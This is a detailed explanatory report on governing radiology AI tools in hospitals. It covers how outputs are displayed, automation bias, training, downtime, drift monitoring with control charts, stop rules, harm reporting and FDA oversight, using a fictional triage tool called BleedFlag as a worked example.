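A hospital can show the AI's output before the radiologist looks at the scan, alongside the images, or after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. Triage software has to run first because it reorders the queue. The hospital could still hide the software's mark on the image until the radiologist has looked at the scan, but a scan's place at the top of the list strongly suggests that the software flagged it.

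Speed is the usual argument for showing the output early. Kim's readers took 136 seconds per scan with the AI and 179 without. But *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found that reading times rose with the AI, from 107 seconds to 122 for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one. Showing the output alongside the images can also improve accuracy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists were better at telling cancers from normal mammograms with the AI on screen. The 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and their reading time stayed at about 30 seconds (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

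Holding back the AI's output until the radiologist has recorded an answer preserves the radiologist's independent judgment. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this arrangement with showing the output from the start. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They also rarely changed their answers and found the AI less useful. A hospital that holds the output back may therefore avoid some of the tool's errors but lose some of its help.

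Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled the few studies that measured reading time for lung nodules on CT in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*. Checking the AI's marks after a first reading added about 78 seconds per scan, while seeing them from the start saved about 11, but both estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no difference. They also warn that trainees who always see the AI's marks may never learn to find nodules themselves, and suggest mixing the two modes. A department could reasonably have residents read each scan before seeing the marks and let senior staff choose either mode.

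However, reading images before seeing the AI's rating may protect radiologists less than it seems to. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, after secretly shifting 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reported that the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and changed their minds toward it in 34% when they saw it after their own reading.

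### Changes to the display

Both figures fell to about 17% or 18% when Pesapane's team added heatmaps, colored overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the AI. Every reader did the heatmap session last, so practice may explain some of the drop. Other experiments were less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covered a study in which clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, described another in which physicians trusted the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it pointed to part of the image, even if the diagnosis was wrong. A hospital should probably not rely on heatmaps as a safeguard until its own radiologists have tried them on cases that the tool gets wrong.

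A simpler change is to tell radiologists whether the opinion they are reviewing came from an AI or a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The four corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether it was an AI or a radiologist, and 13.6% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a colleague. One of the researchers worked for the AI's maker, although the overall result was unfavorable to the product. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first, because it raised more false alarms.

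The effort needed to disagree with the tool also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people, who were labeling data rather than reading scans, corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If radiologists can accept a BleedFlag alert with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, the hospital should expect them to accept too many alerts.

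### What goes into the patient's record

A tool can send its output straight to the archive or the medical record, or the hospital can hold the output until a radiologist has reviewed it. Direct release is faster, so a stroke team might learn of a suspected bleed several minutes before the radiologist's report. It also preserves exactly what the AI produced, which helps anyone who later investigates a mistake.

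In BleedFlag's local test, 57 of the 102 alerts were false, and an emergency physician who saw every alert might act on some of the false ones. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said referring physicians become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. The American College of Radiology recommends against communicating or permanently storing an AI output unless a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the report.

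A hospital can get most of both benefits by putting only reviewed results in the patient's record and keeping the raw output in a separate log with its own retention period. If the hospital wants the stroke team to receive alerts directly, its governance group should first decide whether those physicians can interpret a head CT without the AI. The group also has to check state law, since some states may require the radiologist to report the AI's output.

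Patients may see whatever reaches their record when they log in to an online portal. A family that reads a false "suspected hemorrhage" there could go back to the emergency room. For children, the ACR asks practices to review what parents and guardians can see, and whether rules that delay the release of teenagers' results also apply to AI output.

### What training has to cover

Users need to know what the tool is for, which patients and ages it suits, what its output means, and what its limits are. For BleedFlag, a trainer would explain that it sorts scans and does not diagnose, that its maker intends it for patients aged 22 and over, and that calcium deposits often trigger it. Radiologists should have the manufacturer's instructions within easy reach while working. Technologists need to know which scans the tool expects and how to spot and fix a poor one.

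The choice of teaching cases can affect how much users trust the tool. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct AI findings beforehand to build trust in it. A vendor's demonstration of its best cases will tend to have the same effect. The training in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* was better, although the vendor provided it. Readers watched a 10-minute video and then went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision next to the correct answer. A hospital could build a similar set from its own acceptance test and include many of the bleeds that the tool missed.

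Researchers have tested displays more than training, so it is uncertain how much a course reduces automation bias. Sossavi's readers all had a 30-minute session and a one-page summary of the AI's common failures, so the study can't show what difference the session made. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues that training should cover how the tool fails in local patients and how it affects the reader's perception. General courses exist, such as the RSNA certificate program described in Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026), but a radiologist cannot learn from them how BleedFlag handles calcium.

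The parameter requires further training after each new version or change of intended use. A hospital with 34 radiologists and 15 tools, each updated quarterly, would need 2,040 trainings a year if everyone used every tool. At five minutes each, that is 170 hours, or five per radiologist. Few radiologists would complete the trainings if each took an hour. For most updates, a short notice when the radiologist opens the tool should be enough, with an acknowledgment recorded in the log. Radiologists should get new example cases when a version flags smaller bleeds or raises more false alarms on one scanner.

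### When a triage tool becomes a diagnosis

Off-label use means using a product for a purpose or a group of patients outside its labeling. A radiologist can do this with triage software without noticing. Suppose BleedFlag analyzes 9,000 head scans a year, 5% of them with a bleed, at 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity. It leaves 8,082 scans unflagged, and 45 of those, or about 1 in 180, have a bleed. A radiologist who assumes that an unflagged scan is normal will be right more than 99% of the time, and so will get very little warning that the habit is dangerous.

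Those 45 patients wait their ordinary turn and have their bleeds found if radiologists read every scan properly, but some may go home with an undetected bleed if radiologists only glance at unflagged scans. The hospital tested BleedFlag for sorting scans, where a miss delays diagnosis, so finding 45 of 50 bleeds in that test can't justify relying on the tool to rule bleeds out.

A practice may decide to use a tool off-label, provided it does so knowingly. The governance group should then set targets for the new purpose, test the tool against them, and retrain the users. The group also has to watch for off-label use that nobody has approved, such as an emergency physician discharging patients because no alert appeared.

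### Planned and unplanned downtime

Under the parameter, practices should schedule AI updates for quiet periods and tell the people affected what will be down, for how long, and what to do meanwhile. Qualified end-users should design the procedure for working without the AI or be trained in it. For BleedFlag, the procedure could be as simple as sorting the worklist by the urgency the emergency physician assigned. A tool that measures tumors needs more preparation, because measuring by hand takes time and the department may have to postpone routine scans. Occasional sessions without the AI, which Singh and colleagues suggest for preserving skills, would also serve as practice for an outage.

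An unplanned outage is dangerous mainly while nobody knows about it. At the rates above, BleedFlag raises 918 alerts a year, or about 2.5 a day. About 30 days a year would have no alerts just by chance, so radiologists can't tell an outage from a quiet day. The IT staff should monitor results instead of alerts, for example with an alarm that sounds when the archive has sent five scans and received nothing back. They also need to decide whether the tool will process the missed scans once it is running again, and who will check an alert on a patient who has already left.

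### Records that show the procedures are in use

A record of an actual outage is much better evidence than a written downtime plan, which doesn't show that anyone has followed it. BleedFlag's record might show that the server stopped at 2:10 p.m. on November 19, an alarm went off at 2:55, and radiologists and the emergency department were notified at 3:05. It would also show that the worklist was sorted by clinical urgency until 5:20 and that six missed scans were processed afterwards, producing one alert, for a bleed the radiologist had already reported. If the tool has never failed, the record of a drill can serve instead.

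To check training, a reviewer could pick several names from last month's night shifts and compare the date each person trained on the current version with the date they first used it. Night and weekend staff, particularly temporary staff, are the most likely to have missed a session. The reviewer could also ask a radiologist on duty what it means when BleedFlag raises no alert. The answer "the scan is probably normal" would be worrying even if the radiologist's training log were complete.

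## Monitoring performance and taking a tool offline

An acceptance test measures how one version of a tool performed on one set of scans. If the hospital later replaces a scanner, a new clinic sends it different patients, or the vendor updates the software, that result no longer describes the tool in use. Under the practice parameter, facilities should keep measuring their AI's performance and decide who has the authority to switch it off.

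### What causes drift

The American College of Radiology defines drift as a gradual decline in a model's performance, which may follow a change in its inputs. Guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, *Post deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, lists software updates, shifts in the patient population, and variations in equipment and protocols as causes of change.

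Many of these changes are sudden. If an engineer upgrades a CT scanner one evening, BleedFlag, the fictional triage tool, will receive different images the next morning. An update to BleedFlag itself is also a sudden change. The mix of patients usually changes more slowly. For example, if a hospital takes on more brain surgery, a growing share of its head scans will show surgical clips and old blood.

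The disease may also become rarer among a hospital's patients. If a new outpatient clinic lowered the share of patients with a bleed from 5% to 2%, the share of BleedFlag's alerts that are correct would fall from 44% to 23%, even though the software had no fault for the vendor to fix.

Staff need a dated record of scanner upgrades, protocol changes and new AI versions to trace a drop in performance to its cause. Coombs and colleagues expect staff to spend most of their monitoring time in the weeks after a tool goes live, a scanner is upgraded or the AI version changes, when temporary shifts in performance are most likely.

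Few researchers have measured drift in working hospitals. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed methods for monitoring medical AI and found sparse, varied evidence, much of it from opinion papers and simulations.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, one of the few studies with hospital data, ran two companies' AI tools on past chest X-rays from two hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. The monitoring software flagged a small share of the images as unusual, mostly because of quality problems that staff could fix. The tools' scores stayed stable for most findings. Agreement between the AI and the human readers, measured ten times over three months, held steady at one hospital group and rose at the other.

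This is mildly reassuring, but three months is short enough to miss a scanner replacement. The study also can't show how much accuracy a tool loses after a major upgrade. Hospitals should probably expect most monthly checks to find nothing, which is a reason to keep them inexpensive.

### What to track

The quickest checks don't require anyone to know the right answer for a scan. Staff can count the scans that reach the tool and record each one's scanner, protocol and software version. They can also monitor the images with software such as FAMOS, which converts each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance, then calculates how far that list lies from the usual range. An image far outside the range may be badly exposed or come from a machine with new settings.

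The alert rate is just as easy to obtain. BleedFlag produces 918 alerts a year, or about 77 a month. Chance alone will make the monthly count vary between roughly 52 and 101, so a month with 130 alerts or only 20 needs an explanation.

A hospital should compare its alert rate with its own past rate because normal rates vary widely between places. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices that used Aidoc's bleed detector. The tool flagged 13,569 of the scans (4.1%) as positive. At the one hospital covered in Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, about 20% of head CTs showed a bleed, so a 4% alert rate would be alarming there.

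*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) builds a warning system from such signals. The system compares inputs and outputs with those from when the tool first went live, and uses the model's uncertainty to choose which cases people should review first. When a system like this issues a warning, staff still have to investigate whether the tool, the patients or the connection between computers has changed.

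To measure accuracy, most facilities compare the AI's output with the radiologist's report. Concordance is the share of exams on which the two agree. Staff should also break concordance down by scanner and patient group. This is harder for some groups because hospitals often record ethnicity poorly in the data attached to images, according to a radiologist cited in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025).

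The parameter also calls for reports on calibration, which matters for tools that give a probability. If a tool gives each of 100 scans an 80% probability of disease, about 80 of those patients should have the disease. A tool's probabilities can become too high even while it still ranks scans correctly, and a fixed cut-off will then produce more false alarms.

Practices should log every time a user accepts, rejects or overrides an AI output, in a standard form. Voluntary ratings are a weak substitute. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that 78% of 638 user ratings collected over 13 weeks at one installation were positive. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports the AI returned, so users' opinions of the other 85% are unknown. One of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed said that an agree-or-disagree button is "not monitoring,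 that's alert reporting," and that people often click on the errors and skip the normal cases.

### How Assess-AI works

Assess-AI, the ACR's registry, automatically compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports. The process starts with ACR Connect, a program that the facility installs on its own server or private cloud to collect the AI's result, the radiologist's report, patient demographics and technical details such as the scanner and protocol (ACR, *Assess-AI FAQs*; Coombs et al.).

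The facility then de-identifies the data. The registry requires only one protected identifier, the exam date, which the ACR needs to plot trends. The ACR supplies tools for de-identification, but the facility is responsible for doing it correctly and can preview the data before sending them.

At the registry, software first converts vendors' outputs into a common form, since one product may return a score and another a phrase. A commercial large language model then reads the radiologist's report and answers a question from the ACR, such as whether the radiologist reports a hemorrhage, with "positive" or "negative." The ACR calls this answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If BleedFlag raised an alert and the model's answer is "negative," the registry counts the exam as discordant.

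Facilities can use dashboards to follow concordance over time and compare it with national figures or with hospitals of a similar type, region and trauma level. Other reports show how much data has arrived. Staff should check these first, because a month of 99% concordance means little if a third of the exams are missing.

Facility staff investigate individual disagreements on site. A local file links each coded exam to the patient, and a program called the Forensics App shows the images, the report and the AI output together. A reviewer can then decide whether the AI, the radiologist or the language model was wrong, and send that judgment to the registry.

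The ACR published a technical paper on the registry in its journal in 2026. According to the ACR's announcement, the paper covers the registry's design, infrastructure and functions. The announcement does not include a figure for how often the language model reads a report correctly, which would help a facility decide how much to trust its dashboard. In related work, Rohren and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automatic monitor, and *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) uses several language models for the task.

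By May 2026 the registry could handle at least 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, and assessing bone age and breast density. The ACR's list did not include lung nodules or cancer detection on mammograms, both common uses of AI. A facility with tools for either use may have to make its own comparison.

The 171 facilities enrolled in June 2026 use different products for different diseases, so the national benchmark for a less popular tool could be based on data from only a few of them. A facility that falls below a benchmark should check how many facilities contributed data before treating the result as a concern.

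### A control chart for concordance

Concordance goes up and down from month to month even when nothing has changed, so staff need a way to tell ordinary variation from a real decline. Factories have long used control charts for this, and Chow and colleagues describe a proposal to apply them to medical AI.

Suppose a tool normally agrees with the reports on 95% of exams, and the hospital does 400 exams a month on four equally busy scanners. The usual lower limit lies three standard errors below the baseline. For a baseline share p and n exams, it is:

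Lower limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 exams, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points and the limit is 91.7%. Suppose a software upgrade on scanner 3 reduces agreement there to 85%.

| | Exams a month | Lower limit | Agreement this month | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scanners together | 400 | 91.7% | 92.5% | No |
| Scanners 1, 2 and 4, each | 100 | 88.5% | 95% | No |
| Scanner 3 | 100 | 88.5% | 85% | Yes |

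The problem doesn't show in the hospital's total because the total includes three scanners with normal results. Scanner 3 has a wider margin because it does fewer exams, but its result is still well below its limit.

Actual monthly figures vary around these averages. If scanner 3's true agreement is 85%, its own chart will raise an alarm in about 84% of months, and the chart for the whole hospital will do so in about 25%. With separate charts, the hospital would probably discover the fault in the first month. With only the hospital-wide chart, it could easily take three or four months.

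Separate charts also create more chances for false alarms. A hospital with 15 tools and four scanners would have 60 charts. If each covers 100 exams a month with a 95% baseline, the three-standard-error limit will produce about three false alarms a year across all of them. A two-standard-error limit would detect problems sooner but produce about 20 false alarms a year, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

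The chart is poor at detecting small declines. If agreement on scanner 3 slipped from 95% to 92%, the chart would trigger an alarm in only about one month in ten. The FAMOS researchers used cumulative sum charts, which add up the shortfalls over time. Suppose scanner 3 has 8, 9, 7 and 8 disagreements in four successive months, when 5 a month is normal. No month reaches the 12 disagreements needed for an alarm, but the four-month total is 32 when 20 would be expected, which is much harder to explain by chance.

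The same formula can set the limit for a tool that analyzes more scans. BleedFlag analyzes 750 a month and agrees with the reports on about 94% of them, so its limit is 91.4%, close to the 91% in the hospital's inventory.

### How high concordance can hide a failing tool

Concordance mostly reflects the normal scans because there are so many of them. If 3% of patients have a bleed, even a tool that never raises an alert scores 97%. A tool that starts to miss many bleeds can be just as hard to notice. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a concordance of about 95% on 10,000 exams, 300 of them with a bleed. If it began to miss every bleed and its specificity stayed the same, its concordance would fall only to about 92%.

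| State of the tool | Bleeds flagged | False alarms | Concordance | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 270 of 300 | 485 | 94.9% | 7.6% |
| Missing 40% of bleeds | 180 of 300 | 485 | 94.0% | 6.7% |
| Never raising an alert | 0 of 300 | 0 | 97.0% | 0% |

When the tool starts missing four times as many bleeds, concordance falls by less than one point, and a chart with a limit near 92% will almost never show the change. If the tool stops raising alerts altogether, concordance improves, so a manager who looked only at that number might think the tool was working better.

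The alert rate would immediately show that the dead tool had stopped working. To catch the tool that misses 40% of bleeds, staff need to separately chart the exams that radiologists reported as positive. At 400 exams a month there are only 12 of these, too few for a useful monthly limit, so the hospital could count them by quarter. With 36 bleeds and a normal sensitivity of 90%, the lower limit is 75%, and a drop to 60% would almost certainly put the quarter's result below it.

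A study at Northwell Health, a New York health system, shows the value of reporting agreement separately for positive and negative scans. Researchers compared Aidoc's software for detecting clots in the lungs with radiologists' readings of 32,501 scans over 18 months. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports overall agreement of 97.8%, with 98.2% on negative scans and 93.8% on positive ones. Those numbers imply that about 9% of the scans were positive, so a tool that never raised an alert would have reached about 91% overall agreement. The software did much better than that, but a hospital should watch the figure for positive scans.

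Reports can also be wrong. In the hospital test of VeriScout, another bleed detector, general radiologists found 88% of the bleeds that an expert panel identified. In the study that Radiology Business covered, the radiologists were about 99.5% accurate on 9,954 scans. Even if all their errors were missed bleeds, they found about 97% of the bleeds. Reports are therefore a much better standard in some hospitals than in others, and a facility can't assume that its own are among the more accurate.

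Language models also make labeling errors. A report may read "no new hemorrhage, known subdural collection unchanged," which a model could reasonably label either way. Suppose a model mislabels 2% of reports in each direction. It would label 6 of the 300 reports with a bleed as negative and 194 of the 9,700 without one as positive. A perfect AI tool would then appear to detect only 294 of 488 bleeds, or 60%. A facility that sees such a result should review the cases where the tool and the labels disagree before concluding that the tool is at fault.

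Radiologists who see the AI's output before they write their reports may follow it even when it is wrong, which raises concordance between the two. FAMOS interprets the rising concordance at one of its two hospital groups as a possible sign of this, but the tool could also have improved, or the mix of patients could have become easier. A facility could check by comparing concordance on scans that radiologists read without the AI, perhaps during a planned outage, with concordance on the rest.

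### Better reference standards than the report

A facility can keep using independent expert readings after the acceptance test if it limits their number. If the AI and the report agree on 95% of 400 monthly exams, an expert would have 20 disagreements to review. The expert could also read 30 randomly chosen exams on which the two agreed, to look for bleeds that both missed. At two minutes each, these 50 readings would take less than two hours a month.

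With 3% prevalence, however, 30 random exams will usually contain no more than one bleed. Estimating how often both readers miss the same bleed would take a year or more of such reviews.

Follow-up data come from the patient's later care, such as surgery, a biopsy or another scan. If a patient whose head CT looked normal returns two days later with a large bleed, a radiologist can check whether it was already visible on the first scan. This evidence doesn't depend on the first radiologist's opinion, but it takes time to collect and leaves out patients who went to another hospital or recovered without another scan. Doctors also order more follow-up for patients with an abnormal result, so false alarms tend to be found sooner than misses.

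At a conference AuntMinnie covered in June 2026, Cook said the ACR was working on links to electronic health records to provide better reference standards for AI outputs. Such links might let Assess-AI use some follow-up data automatically. Until then, facilities will mostly have to search the records themselves.

Tools that measure may be better judged by how often people correct them. Some of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed had staff check the AI's outlines of the heart or its measurements of the spine, correct any errors, and record the corrections for the governance group. If staff move the outline in 10% of cases one month and 30% the next, something has probably changed. This works only if staff check carefully, because a tool will look perfect if a tired user accepts everything.

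A hospital could also run two similar models alongside the one it uses and investigate when they disagree with it, a method Chow and colleagues call "predictive divergence." This gives a fast warning without a reference standard, but three models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes. The hospital would also have to obtain and run two extra models.

A sensible arrangement is to use reports for monthly monitoring, have experts review the disagreements and a small random sample, and check follow-up data once or twice a year for diseases where a missed diagnosis does serious harm.

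### Rules for switching a tool off

The governance group should write its rules for taking a tool offline before it needs them, because once a tool has been running for a year, people depend on it and will find reasons to wait for another month of data. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, also advises departments to specify in advance which events require them to reassess or suspend a tool.

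The parameter proposes specific stop rules only for children. Practices should consider them for a significant fall in performance among children, repeated misrouting of children's exams, or a high rate of overrides that persists. It leaves the numbers to the practice. BleedFlag's hospital might adopt rules like these:

| Trigger | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement below 91% in a month | Review every disagreement within a week | The tool's owner |
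| One scanner below its own limit | Stop sending scans from that scanner | Owner or deputy |
| Fewer than 82% of reported bleeds flagged in a quarter | Pause the tool and find the cause | Owner, who then informs the governance group |
| Three children's scans reach the tool in a month | Pause the tool until staff fix the routing | Owner or imaging IT |
| A result appears under the wrong patient's name | Switch the tool off immediately | Any radiologist or IT specialist on duty |

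The 82% trigger comes from the control-chart formula, applied to about 112 bleeds a quarter and a normal sensitivity of 90%.

If only the chair of radiology can take a tool offline, nobody may be able to act when a serious fault appears at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It makes sense to let one person on duty stop the tool and to require the governance group's approval to restart it. If a radiologist switches BleedFlag off unnecessarily, scans go back to their usual order for a few hours, which is less harmful than waiting for a committee while patients may get the wrong results for days.

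Taking some tools offline unnecessarily is more disruptive. A hospital that relies on software to outline organs before radiation treatment may have to postpone appointments if the software is offline. Its stop rules should list the faults that justify that delay, and staff might keep using the tool for a while with a second person checking each outline.

Once the tool is off, staff should first find out whether the software has become less accurate or something around it has failed. In the scanner 3 example, they could rerun the tool on several older scans from that scanner. If the results match the originals, the software still works as it did, and the new images are the likely cause. If they don't match, somebody has changed the software or its settings.

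The hospital also has to decide what to do about patients already affected. Radiologists read every scan that BleedFlag sorts, so a miss usually causes a delay. A tool would be more worrying if its negative results led radiologists to search less carefully. The group might then ask for a second reading of scans from the period when performance was low.

### Rollback and new versions

Rolling back to an earlier version of a tool helps if the new version caused the problem. If a scanner upgrade caused it, the earlier version may perform just as badly, and the hospital should stop using the tool on that scanner's images or ask the vendor for an adjustment. Medical physicists can help write the criteria because they know which scanner changes affect the images.

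Rollback may not be possible, because a vendor that runs its software on its own servers may update all its customers on the same night and withdraw the old version. The governance group should make sure the contract says how long the vendor will keep the previous version available and how much notice it will give of a new one. The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to notify customers before they deploy a new version, and encourages them to list any changes in performance for particular patient groups.

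After an update, staff should repeat the local test on the same scans. BleedFlag version 3.2 found 45 of 50 bleeds, and version 3.3 found 46. One extra bleed is little evidence of improvement, so staff should also check which bleeds each version found. Version 3.3 might have found three additional bleeds but missed two that version 3.2 found. If those two were large and needed urgent surgery, most radiologists would prefer version 3.2 despite its lower score.

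Reusing the same scans makes the comparison fair, but an old test set gradually becomes less useful. If the hospital has bought a scanner since the first test, the set contains no images from it. Staff should add recent cases and run both versions on them. They should also start a new baseline for the control chart after an update, and store the version number with every output to avoid mixing results from different versions.

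BleedFlag's FDA-accepted change plan allows its maker to retrain the model for new scanner types. Retraining could improve results on those scanners but make results slightly worse on older ones. The hospital should check that the update falls within the plan, but it needs to run the local test whether or not it does.

More of the monitoring could move to hospitals. ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* describes a company's petition to exempt some AI products from 510(k) review under certain conditions. In return, manufacturers would commit to monitoring plans that the FDA could audit. Monitoring would have to happen where the tools are used, and the ACR expects much of it to fall on radiologists.

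### Reporting harm

Under the parameter, practices should use peer-learning programs, in which radiologists discuss errors so that colleagues can avoid them, to review complications that may involve AI. This works best if nobody uses the discussion to rank individuals. According to the ACR, users can filter results in Assess-AI's reports by clinician. If a department used this filter to criticize radiologists who often disagree with the AI, its radiologists would learn to agree with it.

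Facilities must also report some events outside the department. Under federal device-reporting rules, a hospital or outpatient imaging center has 10 working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Reporting a malfunction that harmed nobody is voluntary.

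These rules are hard to apply to AI. Suppose BleedFlag misses a bleed, the scan waits 50 minutes in the ordinary queue, and the patient gets worse and needs surgery. The delay may have contributed, or the patient may have needed surgery anyway. A radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the profession must first define an AI adverse event, then set up a way to report it to the vendor.

In the meantime, a facility can write its own definition. It might include any AI error that changed a patient's treatment, delayed it beyond a set time, or occurred three times in a month without harm. Staff would send each case to one named person, who would decide within a few days whether the federal rules apply. The facility should also tell the vendor about the harmless cases, because other hospitals may be reporting the same problem.

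### Why many departments do not monitor yet

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in an early testing phase. The researchers had looked for people with experience or an interest in AI, so radiologists in general were probably monitoring it less. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants, which may have affected their answers. In a larger 2022 survey cited in the study, 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

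The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the reports from past cases by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to read the reports. Others doubted that such software was reliable enough, and one asked how much uncertainty it would add. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the question still applies to any facility that doesn't know how often its model misreads a report.

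Lack of time was the most frequent complaint. One participant did the work "voluntarily without getting paid." If each tool produces 20 disagreements a month and a radiologist spends five minutes on each, 15 tools will take 25 hours a month. No law requires continuous monitoring in radiology, as *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* points out, so radiologists have to fit this review around work that the hospital is required to do.

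Vendors differed in how much they helped. One radiologist said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Privacy rules could also prevent a willing vendor from seeing the cases it needed. Two participants thought vendors should compensate hospitals for performance data, perhaps with a discount or paid research time.

The radiologists advised starting with a simple manual comparison and improving it, and checking tools more often when errors are more dangerous. For example, a hospital might review its stroke software every week and its bone-age software every quarter. A participant in Britain thought that regional imaging networks could help hospitals buy tools jointly and share expertise. One radiologist had learned that colleagues soon stop reporting errors unless they regularly hear what came of their earlier reports.

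## Overseeing AI tools that the FDA does not regulate

When a hospital tests BleedFlag, the fictional triage tool, it starts with the manufacturer's instructions and the results that the FDA reviewed. It has no such instructions or results for a model that its own data scientists built, or for most software that uses a language model to write part of a radiology report. The ACR's accreditation program will cover certain AI that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, so ACR reviewers will have to judge some tools that no regulator has examined.

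### Where device regulation stops

Software that advises clinicians falls outside device regulation only if it meets four legal conditions. The most important in radiology is that the software must not process or analyze a medical image. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) includes making measurements and determining the size or location of a suspected nodule among its examples of analysis. Software that does either is a device, whether or not it uses a language model.

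Software that works only on text can fall outside FDA regulation because a radiologist's written findings are not an image. Suppose a radiologist dictates that a patient has a 9-millimeter lung nodule, and a language model writes the summary at the end of the report, including a recommendation for a follow-up scan based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for such software if a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the text. If the program also analyzes the scan to find or measure the nodule, the FDA's rules apply.

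This is a recent change. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said the agency would have regulated the summary-writing software under its 2022 guidance because the software recommends a specific diagnosis. Lotter also warned that the software could make a wrong recommendation and the radiologist might not catch it.

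Software for urgent decisions does not meet the conditions, because the FDA thinks a clinician probably won't have time to check the basis of the advice. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, so a program that rewrites reports in plain language and tells patients what to do next may be one. Where the FDA has only said it does not intend to enforce the rules, it can start enforcing them without a new law.

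It is less clear whether the FDA regulates tools that hospitals build for themselves. BioWorld's *US Senate evaluates site-specific use of AI in health care* describes a common view that a hospital avoids FDA regulation if it uses an algorithm only on its own patients, because it isn't distributing a product commercially. But according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow*, the FDA's quality-system rules apply to both in-house and commercial AI. Thompson and Snyder (2023), in *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, discuss hospital software alongside other work by providers that the FDA regulates, such as reprocessing single-use devices. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool is exempt because it was built in-house, and the case for exemption would presumably be weaker if the hospital shared the tool with a neighboring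 hospital or charged for it.

European law is more explicit. A hospital in Europe can skip the usual conformity assessment for a device it makes and uses itself, but only if no equivalent commercial device exists and the hospital does not sell or transfer the device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a plan to loosen these conditions. Hospitals could share their devices with others in some circumstances, and could keep relying on the exemption for up to ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared.

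### The FDA's position in late 2026

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department then told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any such device. The comment period closed on October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in policy.

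In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests rating the risk of a generative tool by what the tool does, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A model that drafts a normal chest X-ray report for a radiologist to check would be rated lower risk than one that sends the report itself. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative tools count as devices or how much testing each level of risk would require. The law firm expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed several years later.

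The FDA also raises the idea of assessing these tools somewhat as the profession assesses physicians, through exams, supervision and public reporting. This is because a generative model has more possible combinations of inputs and outputs than anyone could test, whereas a bleed detector has only two possible answers. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards.

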